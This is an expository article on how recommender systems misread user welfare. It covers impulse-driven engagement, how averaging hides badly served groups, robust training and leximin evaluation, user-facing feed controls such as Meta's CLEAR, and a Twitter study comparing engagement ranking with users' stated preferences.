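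Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, find the all-or-nothing decision to visit unrealistic, since people can also come more or less often. The authors, who work at Meta, propose a model in which each session raises the rate of later visits in two ways. One effect comes from impulse and fades quickly, and the other comes from utility and lasts longer. The extra rate of visits t days after a session is

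α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

The first term is the effect of impulse, and the second is the effect of utility. Each α is the expected number of extra visits that the effect directly triggers, and each β is the rate at which that effect fades. Because β₁ is larger than β₂, the effect of impulse fades faster.

The timing of visits matters more than their number. Suppose both effects trigger the same number of visits, with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.1. About 63% of the impulsive visits come within a day, compared with about 10% of the visits due to utility. After a week, almost all the impulsive visits have happened, but half of the visits due to utility are still to come. A company that judged its ranker by next-day retention would therefore mostly reward impulse. Visits a week or more later would be much better evidence of value.

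This result depends on the assumption that impulse fades faster. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave out long-term addiction, in which people keep returning whatever their experience, and they tested the method only on synthetic data. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may also come back out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) does not separate these reasons and treats a return visit as an overall estimate of the user's satisfaction at the end of the previous session. In the example where everyone stays, that estimate would not change even though utility halved.

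### The error differs between people

Differences between people in how the two selves conflict matter considerably for measurement. Kleinberg and colleagues remark on these differences in a footnote, noting that some people can't stop eating nuts while others have no trouble stopping.

Suppose three people use the same feed, all with W = 1 , v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, but p is 0 for the first, 0.5 for the second and 0.8 for the third. Their sessions last 10, 11 and 14 items. The company assumes that each item brings a net utility of 0.5, which is correct for the first person, so it estimates their utilities at 5, 5.5 and 7. Their actual utilities are 5, 4 and 1. The company therefore ranks the three in reverse order, and its estimate is furthest off for the third person, whom it ranks highest.

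A uniform correction would not help much. The company overestimates utility by 2.5 on average, and if it subtracted 2.5 from each estimate, the results would be 2.5, 3 and 4.5. The mean would be right, but every individual estimate would still be wrong and the order would still be backwards.

Anwar and colleagues model this variation by giving each user a weight, λ, between 0 and 1. Users choose the item with the highest value of λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation. Suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a short clip scores 3 and 9. A user with λ = 0.7 chooses the documentary, by 6.2 to 4.8. A user with λ = 0.25 chooses the clip, by 7.5 to 3.5. Only the first user's click identifies the more enriching item, although the documentary would enrich both users more.

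The same remedy can also help one person and harm another. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest treating a break reminder as an item with little value and no moreishness. Suppose every tenth item is a reminder that has no value and never appeals to System 1, with q = 0.99 because it hardly affects System 2's desire for more. For someone with p = 0.8, net utility rises from 1 to about 1.3. For someone with p = 0.2, who had little trouble leaving anyway, it falls from 4.75 to about 3.6. A company that gave reminders to everyone, or to no one, would leave one of these users worse off.

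Users who know their own weaknesses might try to correct the system by ignoring tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines what this would require. In its model, System 2 decides whether to open an item, System 1 decides how long the user stays with it, and the algorithm maximises the time spent. Everyone spends longer on tempting items, but only some users find them less rewarding than the alternative.

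Suppose a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. If the user always opens both, the algorithm will keep recommending the tempting one. For the tempting item to bring less time on average, the user has to open it less than 40% of the time, because 0.4 × 10 minutes equals the other item's four minutes. Each time the user skips it, they give up whatever small reward it offered in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead will find this worthwhile, and that less patient users end up with recommendations that serve the algorithm's objective.

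A "not interested" button takes an extra click to use, but it greatly reduces the foresight users need to steer their recommendations. Without one, people whose impulses and interests conflict must do all the steering, while those who are happy with the tempting items get what they want by default. The same person can be in either position at different times. Someone may want calm music while working and find a favourite singer distracting, then want to hear that singer all evening.

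## The case that an average hides badly served users

Even if a company knew exactly how satisfied each user was, it would still have to combine millions of scores to decide which ranker to launch. Taking their mean would hide who had gained and who had lost. Ekstrand and colleagues object to averaging because almost any change helps some people and hurts others. The mean can rise even when most people lose, as mean clicks per user did on the hypothetical platform with 20 heavy users and 80 light ones.

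### What a fuller evaluation would ask

Ekstrand and colleagues want evaluations to answer six questions:

- How does quality vary across users, needs and items, and does the system leave some of them behind?
- Does it serve different groups about equally well, or do the worst results fall on people who are often marginalised elsewhere too?
- When one system beats another, do many people benefit, or do a few gain a lot while others lose?
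- How likely is the improvement to hold up under different assumptions and in a repeat of the experiment?
- How much do the results depend on missing or mistaken data?
- How much do they change with resampled data or a different random starting point for training?

The first three concern differences between people, and the rest concern uncertainty. A significance test on the mean covers only part of the uncertainty and none of the differences. Ekstrand and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of search systems. In one pair, the mean scores differed by 0.003, which was statistically significant, but no query's score changed by more than 0.04, so users would probably not have noticed. In the other pair, the means differed by 0.06, which was not significant, although some queries scored 0.6 worse and others 0.4 better.

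Looking at the spread can also change a decision. When Ekstrand and colleagues compared two algorithms on film ratings, most of the gain in the mean came from better recommendations for women, whom the old algorithm had served less well. When they repeated the experiment 50 times, the overall gain was unstable but the narrower gap between women and men persisted. A company that looked only at the significance of the overall gain might have rejected the new algorithm. (They warn that searching through many groups for a favourable result would be a misuse of the method.)

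### Why choosing the mean is a moral choice

Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, distinguishes measuring how useful a list of results is to one person from combining many people's scores into a judgment of the system. Researchers can check the first kind of measure against that person's preferences. They often have no comparable evidence for checking the second, because the right way to combine scores depends on how benefits ought to be shared. Diaz therefore treats using the mean as a moral choice, even when researchers do it out of habit, and compares three principles.

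The Pareto property requires that system A be judged better than system B if at least one person is better off under A and nobody is worse off. Judging systems by their median utility violates even this weak requirement, because raising the worst-served user's utility as far as the median helps that user and harms nobody, but leaves the median unchanged.

Average utilitarianism ranks systems by mean utility, (1/n) Σ uᵢ, where uᵢ is the utility of user i. For a fixed set of users, this gives the same ranking as total utility.

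The difference principle comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Applied to individual users, it ranks systems by how well they serve the worst-off user. In Diaz's account of Rawls's reasoning, people who didn't know which position they would occupy would choose the arrangement in which the worst-off person does best.

Diaz compares a system that gives three users utilities of [1, 0, 0] with one that gives them [0.3, 0.3, 0.3]. Average utilitarianism favours the first because its mean is higher (0.33 against 0.30), although two of the users get nothing. The difference principle favours the second because its worst-off user gets 0.3 rather than 0. The Pareto property favours neither, because each system is better for at least one user. Most decisions about rankers involve this kind of trade-off, and a company that decides by the mean is implicitly applying average utilitarianism.

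### How a neglected group shrinks

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, added the practical objection that the damage can grow over time. Engineers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, where a higher loss means a worse prediction. If a group supplies 5% of the data, reducing its loss by 1 lowers the average by only 0.05, the same as reducing everyone else's loss by about 0.053. When the two reductions conflict, the model will tend to fit the majority.

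The small group therefore gets worse predictions, and more of its members leave. The company then retrains the model on data from the people who remain. The group now has even less weight, so its predictions get worse again.

In the paper's model, the expected number of users from group k in the next round is

Nₖ(t + 1) = Nₖ(t) × ν(Lₖ(t)) + bₖ

Here Lₖ is the group's average loss, ν is the share of users who stay at that level of loss, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. Retention ν falls as loss rises.

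The simplest example has two groups of users, one that wants a value of −1 and one that wants +1. The model has to choose a single value for everybody. A user's loss is the squared distance between that value and the one they want, and the fraction of users who stay each round is e^(−loss). If the groups are the same size, 0 gives the lowest average loss. Both groups then have a loss of 1 and keep 37% of their members each round.

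This fair starting point does not last. Suppose 1,000 people join each group every round, and chance gives the +1 group a small lead. The model produces these figures:

| Round | Users who want +1 | Users who want −1 | Value chosen | Loss of +1 group | Loss of −1 group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,645 | 1,519 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1,775 | 1,436 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.99 |
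| 20 | 2,211 | 1,273 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.61 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 3,873 | 1,110 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 2.42 | 0.69 |

The company would see nothing wrong, because average loss falls by almost a third, the number of users grows by more than half, and overall retention rises from 37% to 66%. But the smaller group's loss more than doubles, and by round 30 only 9% of its members stay from one round to the next. The average improves partly because users who leave no longer count toward it, as when light users left the hypothetical platform. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) also notes this effect in this model.

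Hashimoto and colleagues worked out when a fair start becomes unstable. If k groups have equal sizes and equal losses, any small disturbance will grow whenever

ρ > k(1 − ν) / (−ν′)

The left side, ρ, measures how strongly a shift in the groups' shares changes their losses once the company retrains the model. It is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the slopes of the groups' losses. The −ν′ on the right side is how fast retention falls as loss rises. In the example, ρ is 4 and the right side is about 3.4, so the lead grows, at first by about 10% a round.

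If users were less sensitive to loss, the same model could be stable. If half of them stayed at a loss of 1, and each additional 0.1 of loss drove away only one more user in a hundred, the right side would be 2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 10, and the lead would shrink by 30% a round. The danger also disappears when one model suits every group equally well, because ρ is then zero. A recommender that adapts to each user should have less of this conflict than a radio station, but some will remain wherever different users' data pull the same model in different directions.

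### Training for the worst case

A company often can't simply give small groups more weight, because it doesn't know who belongs to which group, or even which groups matter. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore proposed a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which protects groups without identifying them. It minimises the average loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit, rather than the average loss on the data as they stand.

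The limit on reweighting depends on the smallest group the company wants to protect. If that group's share is α, the reweighted data may differ from the original by up to (1/α − 1)², as measured by chi-squared divergence. This range includes the reweighting that counts only that group's members. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the loss of any group of that size or larger, so reducing it lowers the upper bound on the loss of every such group.

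In practice, engineers can choose a threshold η and minimise the average of

max(loss − η, 0)²

Examples with a loss below η contribute nothing, and those far above it count heavily. With η = 1, losses of 0.8, 1.5 and 3 contribute 0, 0.25 and 4. The loss of 3 therefore counts sixteen times as much as the loss of 1.5, rather than twice as much as it would under ordinary training.

The paper tests the method on a case where 90% of users want −1, 10% want +1, and each user's loss is the distance between the model's output and the value they want. Average training produces an output of about −1, and robust training produces one close to 0. An output of exactly 0 would halve the minority's loss from 2 to 1, but raise the majority's from 0 to 1 and the average from 0.2 to 1. Whether that is an improvement depends on which of Diaz's principles one accepts.

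Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems with people. They used 366,361 tweets in two dialects, which they call African-American English and Standard-American English, and trained simple next-word models on five mixtures of the two, once with average training and once with robust training. They then paid people online to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects using one of the ten systems. In a thousand responses, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such a system again.

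The researchers used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, with only slight losses for the majority. If the number of newcomers stays constant, that rise in retention would eventually double the size of the group, since 1/(1 − 0.85) is twice 1/(1 − 0.70).

These figures support the mechanism less directly than they seem to. Nobody actually left a service, the company was imaginary, and participants typed assigned tweets regardless of their own dialect. Unexpectedly, participants typing in the minority dialect were more satisfied under robust training than those typing in the majority dialect, apparently because people valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss had not captured that difference, so the proxy problem also arose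 in this experiment, which was designed to address averaging.

### What later work found

Later theory has supported the feedback loop but qualified it. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extended the retention model and found that the loop still reinforced itself. Both papers assume a single service, but Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, let people move between several services, each of which retrains on its own users. Young people whom one platform serves badly can then move to another, which learns their tastes from their data.

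In that model, the total loss across all users never rises, and the groups tend to sort themselves among the services. But in simulations that kept adding competing services, some groups ended up worse off even though the total loss fell. Even when the total loss is as low as possible, a very small group can have an arbitrarily high loss because it contributes almost nothing to the total.

Robust training has had a more mixed record. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested it on larger tasks and found it unstable. On a set of celebrity photographs, it raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 53.9% to 67.8%, but average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 83.9%. On data about criminal reoffending, it was slightly worse on both measures than training to minimise average error. When they removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training examples, robust training became stable and accurate,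 which suggested that outliers such as mislabelled cases had caused the problems.

Repeated retraining can cause a different kind of instability. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) constructed a case in which robust training favours whichever group did worse in the last round. Members of the other group then leave, so the next round favours them, and the model alternates between the same two values forever. The researchers proposed gentler penalties on high losses and proved that, under certain conditions, the model then stabilises.

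The approach has nevertheless spread. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) cites its use to improve the worst user experience in recommender systems. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says that a version for known groups is widely adopted, but that outliers still tend to dominate the worst case.

### Whether the total matters more

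A utilitarian can accept all these facts and still prefer the mean. If one system gives three users [1, 1, 0.2] and another gives them [0.3, 0.3, 0.3], the second is better under the difference principle. But choosing it means two users each lose 0.7 so that the third can gain 0.1, which many would consider too large a loss for the gain.

None of the three papers refutes this. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method is subject to the standard criticisms of Rawls, including that it is extremely averse to risk, and they leave the philosophical question open. Diaz presents worst-case evaluation as a complement to the mean. Diaz says the mean may suit a provider that wants to maximise engagement, while worst-case performance may matter more to one committed to equal access, a commitment common in librarians' codes of ethics. Ekstrand and colleagues recommend that researchers keep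 reporting the mean alongside other statistics.

Hashimoto and colleagues mention a position between the two principles, which they attribute to the economist John Harsanyi. A utilitarian can hold that an improvement matters less to someone who is already well served. For example, if the value of a utility u is √u, [0.3, 0.3, 0.3] has a total value of 1.64 and ranks above [1, 0, 0], which has 1, but [1, 1, 0.2] ranks above both with 2.45. This position avoids the extreme conclusions of both principles, but a company still needs the whole distribution to calculate the total value.

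The feedback loop gives even a strict utilitarian a reason to look beyond the current average, since people who leave get nothing from the service in future. But in the radio example, the total number of users grew as the minority shrank, so a company that cared only about growth would have had no reason to intervene.

### Whether anyone could serve the worst-off user

Some users get poor results from every system, perhaps because their histories contain errors or the catalogue has nothing for them. Comparing systems by their single worst-served user is then useless. When Diaz compared 21 recommenders on each of three datasets, all of them tied on this measure.

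Diaz's answer is a rule called leximin. It compares the worst-off users under each system, moves to the next worst if they tie, and so on until it finds a difference. Leximin satisfies both the difference principle and the Pareto property, and it distinguished all 21 recommenders from one another. When many users score zero, it amounts to choosing the system with the fewest such users.

Leximin and the mean ranked most pairs of these recommenders the same way, despite the philosophical contrast between them. Diaz's correlations imply that the two rules ranked 34 of the 210 possible pairs differently on one dataset, 24 on another and 9 on the third. The rules usually differed more on the search systems in the same paper.

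Leximin helps with evaluation, but robust training still puts the most weight on the worst cases. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn that the "least advantaged group" this training finds may consist mainly of cases the model got wrong rather than a disadvantaged community. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. Zhai and colleagues answered that it could, by ignoring a small fraction of examples with the highest losses at each step. This improved both average and worst-group accuracy on the reoffending data, but average accuracy on the photographs remained far below that of ordinary training.

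A user with rare tastes can look exactly like an error. On the photographs, ignoring 0.5% of the examples worked best, while the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data. The method could have ignored every member of a group half that size. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to decide which version of each model to keep, and found no satisfactory way to do so without them. Their method can train a model without group labels, but a company would still need them to choose the final version.

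### Whether extreme scores are mostly noise

The lowest scores are also the least reliable. Suppose 1,000 users each have a 4% chance of clicking on any item, and each sees 25 items. About 360 of them will click on nothing. A company that ranked users by click rate would find a large, badly served group even though all the users were equally likely to click.

Ekstrand and colleagues recommend giving confidence intervals for every statistic, including medians and percentiles, and repeating runs with different samples of the data. Diaz suggests smoothing leximin by averaging each user's score with those of the users next to them in the ranking. Including more users in each average brings the result closer to the ordinary mean.

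Smoothing would not help in the example, because the users next to someone with no clicks have no clicks either. Measuring the 360 users again would help, because their click rate over their next 25 views should return to about 4%, whereas a group that the system really served badly would stay near the bottom.

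## The case for letting users say what they want

With mean scores, worst-case scores and robust training, the company decides what counts as serving someone well. A different view is that no central metric can determine what a particular person wants, so that person should be able to tell the system.

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives the example of someone whose friend is waiting for test results for a serious illness. For two weeks this person reads everything about the illness and watches explainer videos. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. The person wanted this content at the time, rather than clicking on impulse, but no longer does. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, asks why last month's behaviour should count for more than a deliberate request today.

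Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a related argument in a June 2026 statement, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. He argued that people used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but that this choice mattered less as feeds filled with posts from accounts they didn't follow. The system learned from what they tapped and viewed, without letting them say what they wanted. Mosseri still considers recommendations valuable, and says giving people more control is in Instagram's business interest.

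A company could accept all this and still treat a request as one more piece of evidence, weighted by how well it predicts what the person will enjoy. Trattner wants some requests to bind the system. If someone removes a topic for a month, the system should keep it out for that month even if they read a related article. A softer request to see less of something can remain adjustable.

### Buttons, lists and written requests

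The oldest of these controls are buttons on individual posts. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, when an Instagram user selects "Not Interested", the system stops showing posts from that author and tries to demote similar ones. Users can also hide recommendations that contain certain words, or switch to a feed that shows only accounts they follow.

A click on a feedback button doesn't show why the user clicked it. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022), which introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons on Facebook, gives the example of a user who clicks "Show Less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible. The user may be tired of the cousin or of cars. These clicks are also rare, since someone might use the buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day. Meta therefore first trained its model to predict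 likes and shares, then adjusted it using the button clicks. The model estimates which button each person would choose for each post, even for people who have never used either.

Instagram now similarly predicts how likely a user would be to click "Interested" if the app asked, using inputs that include what the user has reshared before. For most posts, the system therefore infers the stated preference from behaviour, which brings back the problem of using behaviour as a proxy for what users want.

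Topic lists let users correct a system's broader inferences about their interests. Instagram's version, Your Algorithm, shows these inferred interests and lets users add or remove them. It launched for short videos in December 2025 and expanded to the main feed in June 2026. TikTok also offers topic controls but tells users that these do not eliminate a subject entirely. A general reset is less precise. Instagram's reset restarts personalisation from later interactions, so someone who wants to drop one topic also loses what the system had learned correctly, and the system can relearn the unwanted topic.

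Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) then announced a way to make requests in writing. Users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, can write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and say what they want more or less of. The request changes their feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own. Meta did not disclose how it weighs these requests against other signals or handles conflicting ones, as PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* points out.

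Facebook began to accept written instructions on 13 October 2026. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a user who marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested" may also be asked why. The answer could show whether the user was reacting to the person who posted or to the topic. Meta said in its announcement that language models interpret the interests, context and intent behind a request, and that recommendations adapt within the same session (quoted at length in Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*).

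Meta says it combines the instructions with behavioural signals, as Trattner notes. In *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that, according to a later post on Meta's engineering blog, topics a user has just added get extra weight for a limited period.

### How CLEAR uses a stated interest

Meta's engineers describe the system behind Instagram's topic list in much more detail in *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026). A language model reads a selection of the user's recent activity and proposes interests in plain words, such as "reality TV". The system then searches the user's history for events that support each interest and drops any interest with fewer than three.

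This check makes the list more accurate but less complete. The share of listed interests that matched a reference profile written by a language model rose from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of reference interests that appeared on the list fell from 46.2% to 28.7%. An interest is likely to fail the check if the person has only just developed it or if the system has rarely given them a chance to pursue it.

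Users can add such interests themselves. Someone might remove reality TV and add painting, even if nothing in their history suggests an interest in painting. The system stores both edits separately from its own inferences, which cannot overwrite them. To find painting videos, it searches for the word and for rephrasings suited to the user, looks for videos whose numerical descriptions are close to that of the interest, and uses any relevant past viewing to find similar videos. A generative model can supply more.

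The videos then compete with everything else the system could recommend. CLEAR temporarily raises their ranking scores and can reserve a few of the top positions for them. It also counts how many painting videos the user has recently seen, and holds back more before they take over the feed. If the user responds well, those responses enter the ordinary behavioural data, and the main recommender begins to find painting videos by itself.

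Guo and colleagues tested the process on Instagram by randomly assigning users to versions with more and more of its parts turned off. They measured how often a new interest led to at least one matching video the same day. Removing the ranking boosts lowered that rate by 8.7 percentage points, then removing the reserved positions lowered it by another 11.1 and the dedicated searches by another 13.7. The total loss was 33.5 points, though removing the parts in a different order could have changed how much of the loss was attributed to each.

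The experiment establishes that adding a topic changes what people see. With the full system enabled, users who went on to watch more than ten videos got at least one matching video for an average of 79.6% of the interests they had declared that day. One matching video is a low bar, though, and some would have appeared anyway.

### Whether the summaries are right

People can correct a list of their interests only if they can tell which ones describe them. In Meta's review, 393 users rated 7,261 interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. On average, each person rated 18 or 19 interests and found about two errors. Because the figure pools all the ratings, it doesn't show whether everyone had a couple of errors or a few people had lists that were mostly wrong.

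Users' reasons for rejecting an interest fit Trattner's argument well. In 41% of cases they had viewed the content without being personally interested in it, in 29% the interest had been temporary, and in 21% the topic did not interest them. The system had found at least three supporting events for each interest on the list, so more evidence of the same kind would not necessarily have corrected these mistakes.

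Google researchers surveyed thousands of American users of a large video platform for *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Each participant saw three videos from one cluster of their viewing history. If they remembered watching them, they rated a label that a language model had written for the cluster. More than 80% said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, and 71% expressed a strong interest in seeing more on the topic. If the same people answered both questions, at least 9% found the label accurate but did not express a strong interest in seeing more.

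In a second survey, 57% preferred the model's labels to topics from an existing database, and another 20% rated the two equally. Most complaints were that the summaries missed main interests, inferred interests from occasional viewing, listed outdated interests or repeated themselves. Users could fix each of these errors in a few seconds with an editable list, but Wang and colleagues leave such a list to future work.

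### More likes and less viewing

Guo and colleagues also looked at how people with at least one declared interest responded to recommendations that matched it. They compared these recommendations with the others the same people received and with videos people watched through Instagram's search.

| Response to recommendations that matched a declared interest | Against other recommendations | Against videos found by search |
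|---|---|---|
| Like rate | 11.55% against 9.90% | 1.9 times as high |
| Positive taps on content controls for each negative one | 6.44 against 2.95 | Not reported |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 percentage points higher | 8.4 percentage points lower |
| Viewing time per item | 10% lower | 26% higher |

The matching recommendations look better than the others in the feed when judged by likes or control taps, but worse when judged by skips or viewing time. The tap ratios work out to about 13% negative taps on matching items, compared with 25% on the rest.

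A ranking formula has to resolve that disagreement by weighting likes against viewing time. Suppose people view ordinary recommendations for an average of ten seconds. A thousand matching recommendations would then bring 16.5 more likes than a thousand ordinary ones, but 1,000 fewer seconds of viewing. The matching recommendations would score higher only if the company valued a like at more than about 61 seconds of viewing. At a lower value, a system that followed the formula would show people less of what they had asked for.

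None of this proves that stating an interest caused the difference. Guo and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, since no one assigned the two collections of videos at random. People may declare interests in subjects that they readily like, or whose videos happen to be short. The system also gives videos about new interests prominent positions before it has data on which painting videos this user enjoys, which could explain some of the skips. To find out whether people were better off, Meta would have to randomise access to the controls and ask users about their feeds, for instance through surveys in the app.

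### Few people use the controls

Many users never use these controls, and some don't know they exist. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) found that 44% of their survey participants were unaware of YouTube's "Not interested" button. Of those who knew about it, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or a little under half of all participants.

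Low use also makes a good feature look unimportant in an A/B test. If 2% of users write instructions and their satisfaction rises by half a point on a five-point scale, the platform's mean rises by only 0.01 points. The company might conclude that the feature wasn't worth its cost, even though it helped those users considerably.

Meta's 2022 model offers a partial answer by applying what it learns from people who use the buttons to others with similar histories. But people who don't use the buttons still depend on an inference, which will be least reliable for those who don't resemble anyone who does. Trattner accepts that controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

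### When people ask for one thing and watch another

The person who asks for documentaries but watches comedies every evening is a harder case for this view. CLEAR's design is a compromise in which a declared interest stays on the list until the user changes it, but the ranking boost is temporary. After an initial period, the system fetches extra videos for an interest only if recent views pass a threshold. Someone who asked for documentaries and kept skipping them could therefore see fewer of them while "documentaries" remained on their list.

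That is sensible if the person has lost interest, but it defeats the purpose if they made the request to counter a habit. The system could ask, as Facebook now does after some clicks, instead of guessing from the skips, or it could let people say how long a request should last when they make it.

Requests can be impulsive too. Someone might remove football after a painful defeat, or ask for celebrity gossip at midnight, and Infante and colleagues' doubts about which of a person's conflicting choices reveals their real preference apply here. Trattner's proposal rests on the person's right to decide, so it doesn't require requests to reflect better judgement than behaviour does. A clear time limit would reduce the harm from a bad decision.

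European law so far requires less than this. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them, and the largest platforms must also offer an option that does not rely on profiling. Neither duty specifies how long a platform must follow a user's instruction. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

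### Audits of the controls

Controls may also work less well than advertised. Ricks and McCrosky, in a 2022 Mozilla Foundation report that Guo and colleagues cite, called YouTube's user controls ineffective in their title. Liu and colleagues got a more favourable result a year later using automated accounts. Each account watched many videos on an assigned topic until the topic took up more of its homepage, then tried one method of removing it. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average.

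Real users who knew about the button were less impressed, rating its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. An automated account repeatedly objects to the same topic and does little else, whereas a person may click the button once and later watch a related video. A persistent user can therefore achieve the 88%, but a typical user probably achieves less.

TikTok users have reported that the app keeps showing them similar, sometimes harmful, content after they press "Not Interested". *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to test such complaints with automated accounts on the mobile app, whereas earlier audits had mainly studied the website. It also cautions that a control can have a detectable effect and still fall short of what users expect.

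Unwanted topics do return, according to Meta's own data. Instagram's existing filter removed videos in clusters linked to a suppressed interest, but ordinary recommendations could still include related videos. When Guo and colleagues also demoted similar videos for a random group of users, the share of suppressed interests that reappeared fell by a relative 11.8% on the same day and 24.0% at 28 days. If 30% had been reappearing at 28 days, for example, the change would have reduced that to about 23%.

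## How far engagement and stated satisfaction come apart

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a company can misread its users by watching what they do, but their model does not show how often this happens. To find out, researchers need evidence of both what people do with recommendations and what they say about those same recommendations. Few studies have both. The most detailed one is of Twitter, a few months before it became X.

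### Twitter's two feeds, rated tweet by tweet

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and five colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The extension covered the page while it collected them, so nobody read the tweets before the survey. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

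Participants rated the engagement feed 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed, a statistically significant but tiny difference. One standard deviation is about 0.36 points on a scale from −1 to 1, so the gain is roughly 0.02 points. Participants wanted 64.8% of the tweets in the engagement feed and 62.6% of those in the chronological feed, or about one more wanted tweet in every 46. They rejected 13% of the tweets in each feed.

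However, participants rated political tweets in the engagement feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, and rejected 22% of them, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. The two feeds contained similar numbers of political tweets, so the algorithm must have done better on other subjects to produce the overall gain of 0.06.

Anger probably explains part of the loss. Participants judged that 62% of the political tweets in the engagement feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Across tweets on all subjects, the engagement feed made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations and happier by 0.12. The researchers had predicted more happiness and less anger, because they assumed that a company testing for retention would favour pleasant feelings.

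Twitter had already found in its own A/B tests that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed. The contrast between that result and the ratings is suggestive, but the ratings don't measure how much someone liked a tweet, since "yes" covers both a mildly welcome post and the best thing a person read all week. If ranking mostly adds a few excellent tweets, the ratings would leave out much of its value. Participants also had to consider every tweet, whereas on the real site they could have scrolled past the dull ones.

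The chronological feed is also a biased standard, because it favours accounts that post constantly. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and only 14 times in the engagement feeds. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 in the engagement feeds. The news site Platformer alleged during the study that Twitter had altered its code to promote Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. Some of what people rejected may therefore reflect Twitter in that month more than engagement ranking in general.

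### What happened when users' answers set the order

The researchers built a third feed from the same material by keeping the ten tweets that each person had rated highest out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. They built a fourth feed the same way, but first took half a point off the rating of any tweet that expressed hostility towards a political opponent. The table gives the difference between each feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

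| | Engagement feed | Ranked by stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like these | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Tweets are partisan | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Tweets are hostile to political opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |

The new feed's average rating was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the chronological feed and 0.53 for the engagement feed. By this measure, Twitter's ranking achieved only about a twentieth of the improvement possible with these tweets. However, the comparison favors the new feed because the researchers judged it by the same answers they had used to build it. A real system would have to predict those answers. It would also choose from thousands of tweets instead of twenty, which could make the results better or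 worse.

An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that ranking by stated preference had the side effect of reducing the share of political tweets that came from the other political side. That share was 11% in the chronological feed, 16% in the engagement feed, and lower than both in the stated-preference feed. Users rejected attacks on their own side but tolerated attacks on their opponents, which appeared in 33% of political tweets in the stated-preference feed and 34% in the engagement feed.

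The tie-breaking rule cut that share to 17% without lowering the ratings. This was possible because people wanted about 13 of their 20 tweets on average, so there were usually other wanted tweets to swap in. The rule still ranked a hostile tweet that someone wanted above a friendly one they felt indifferent about.

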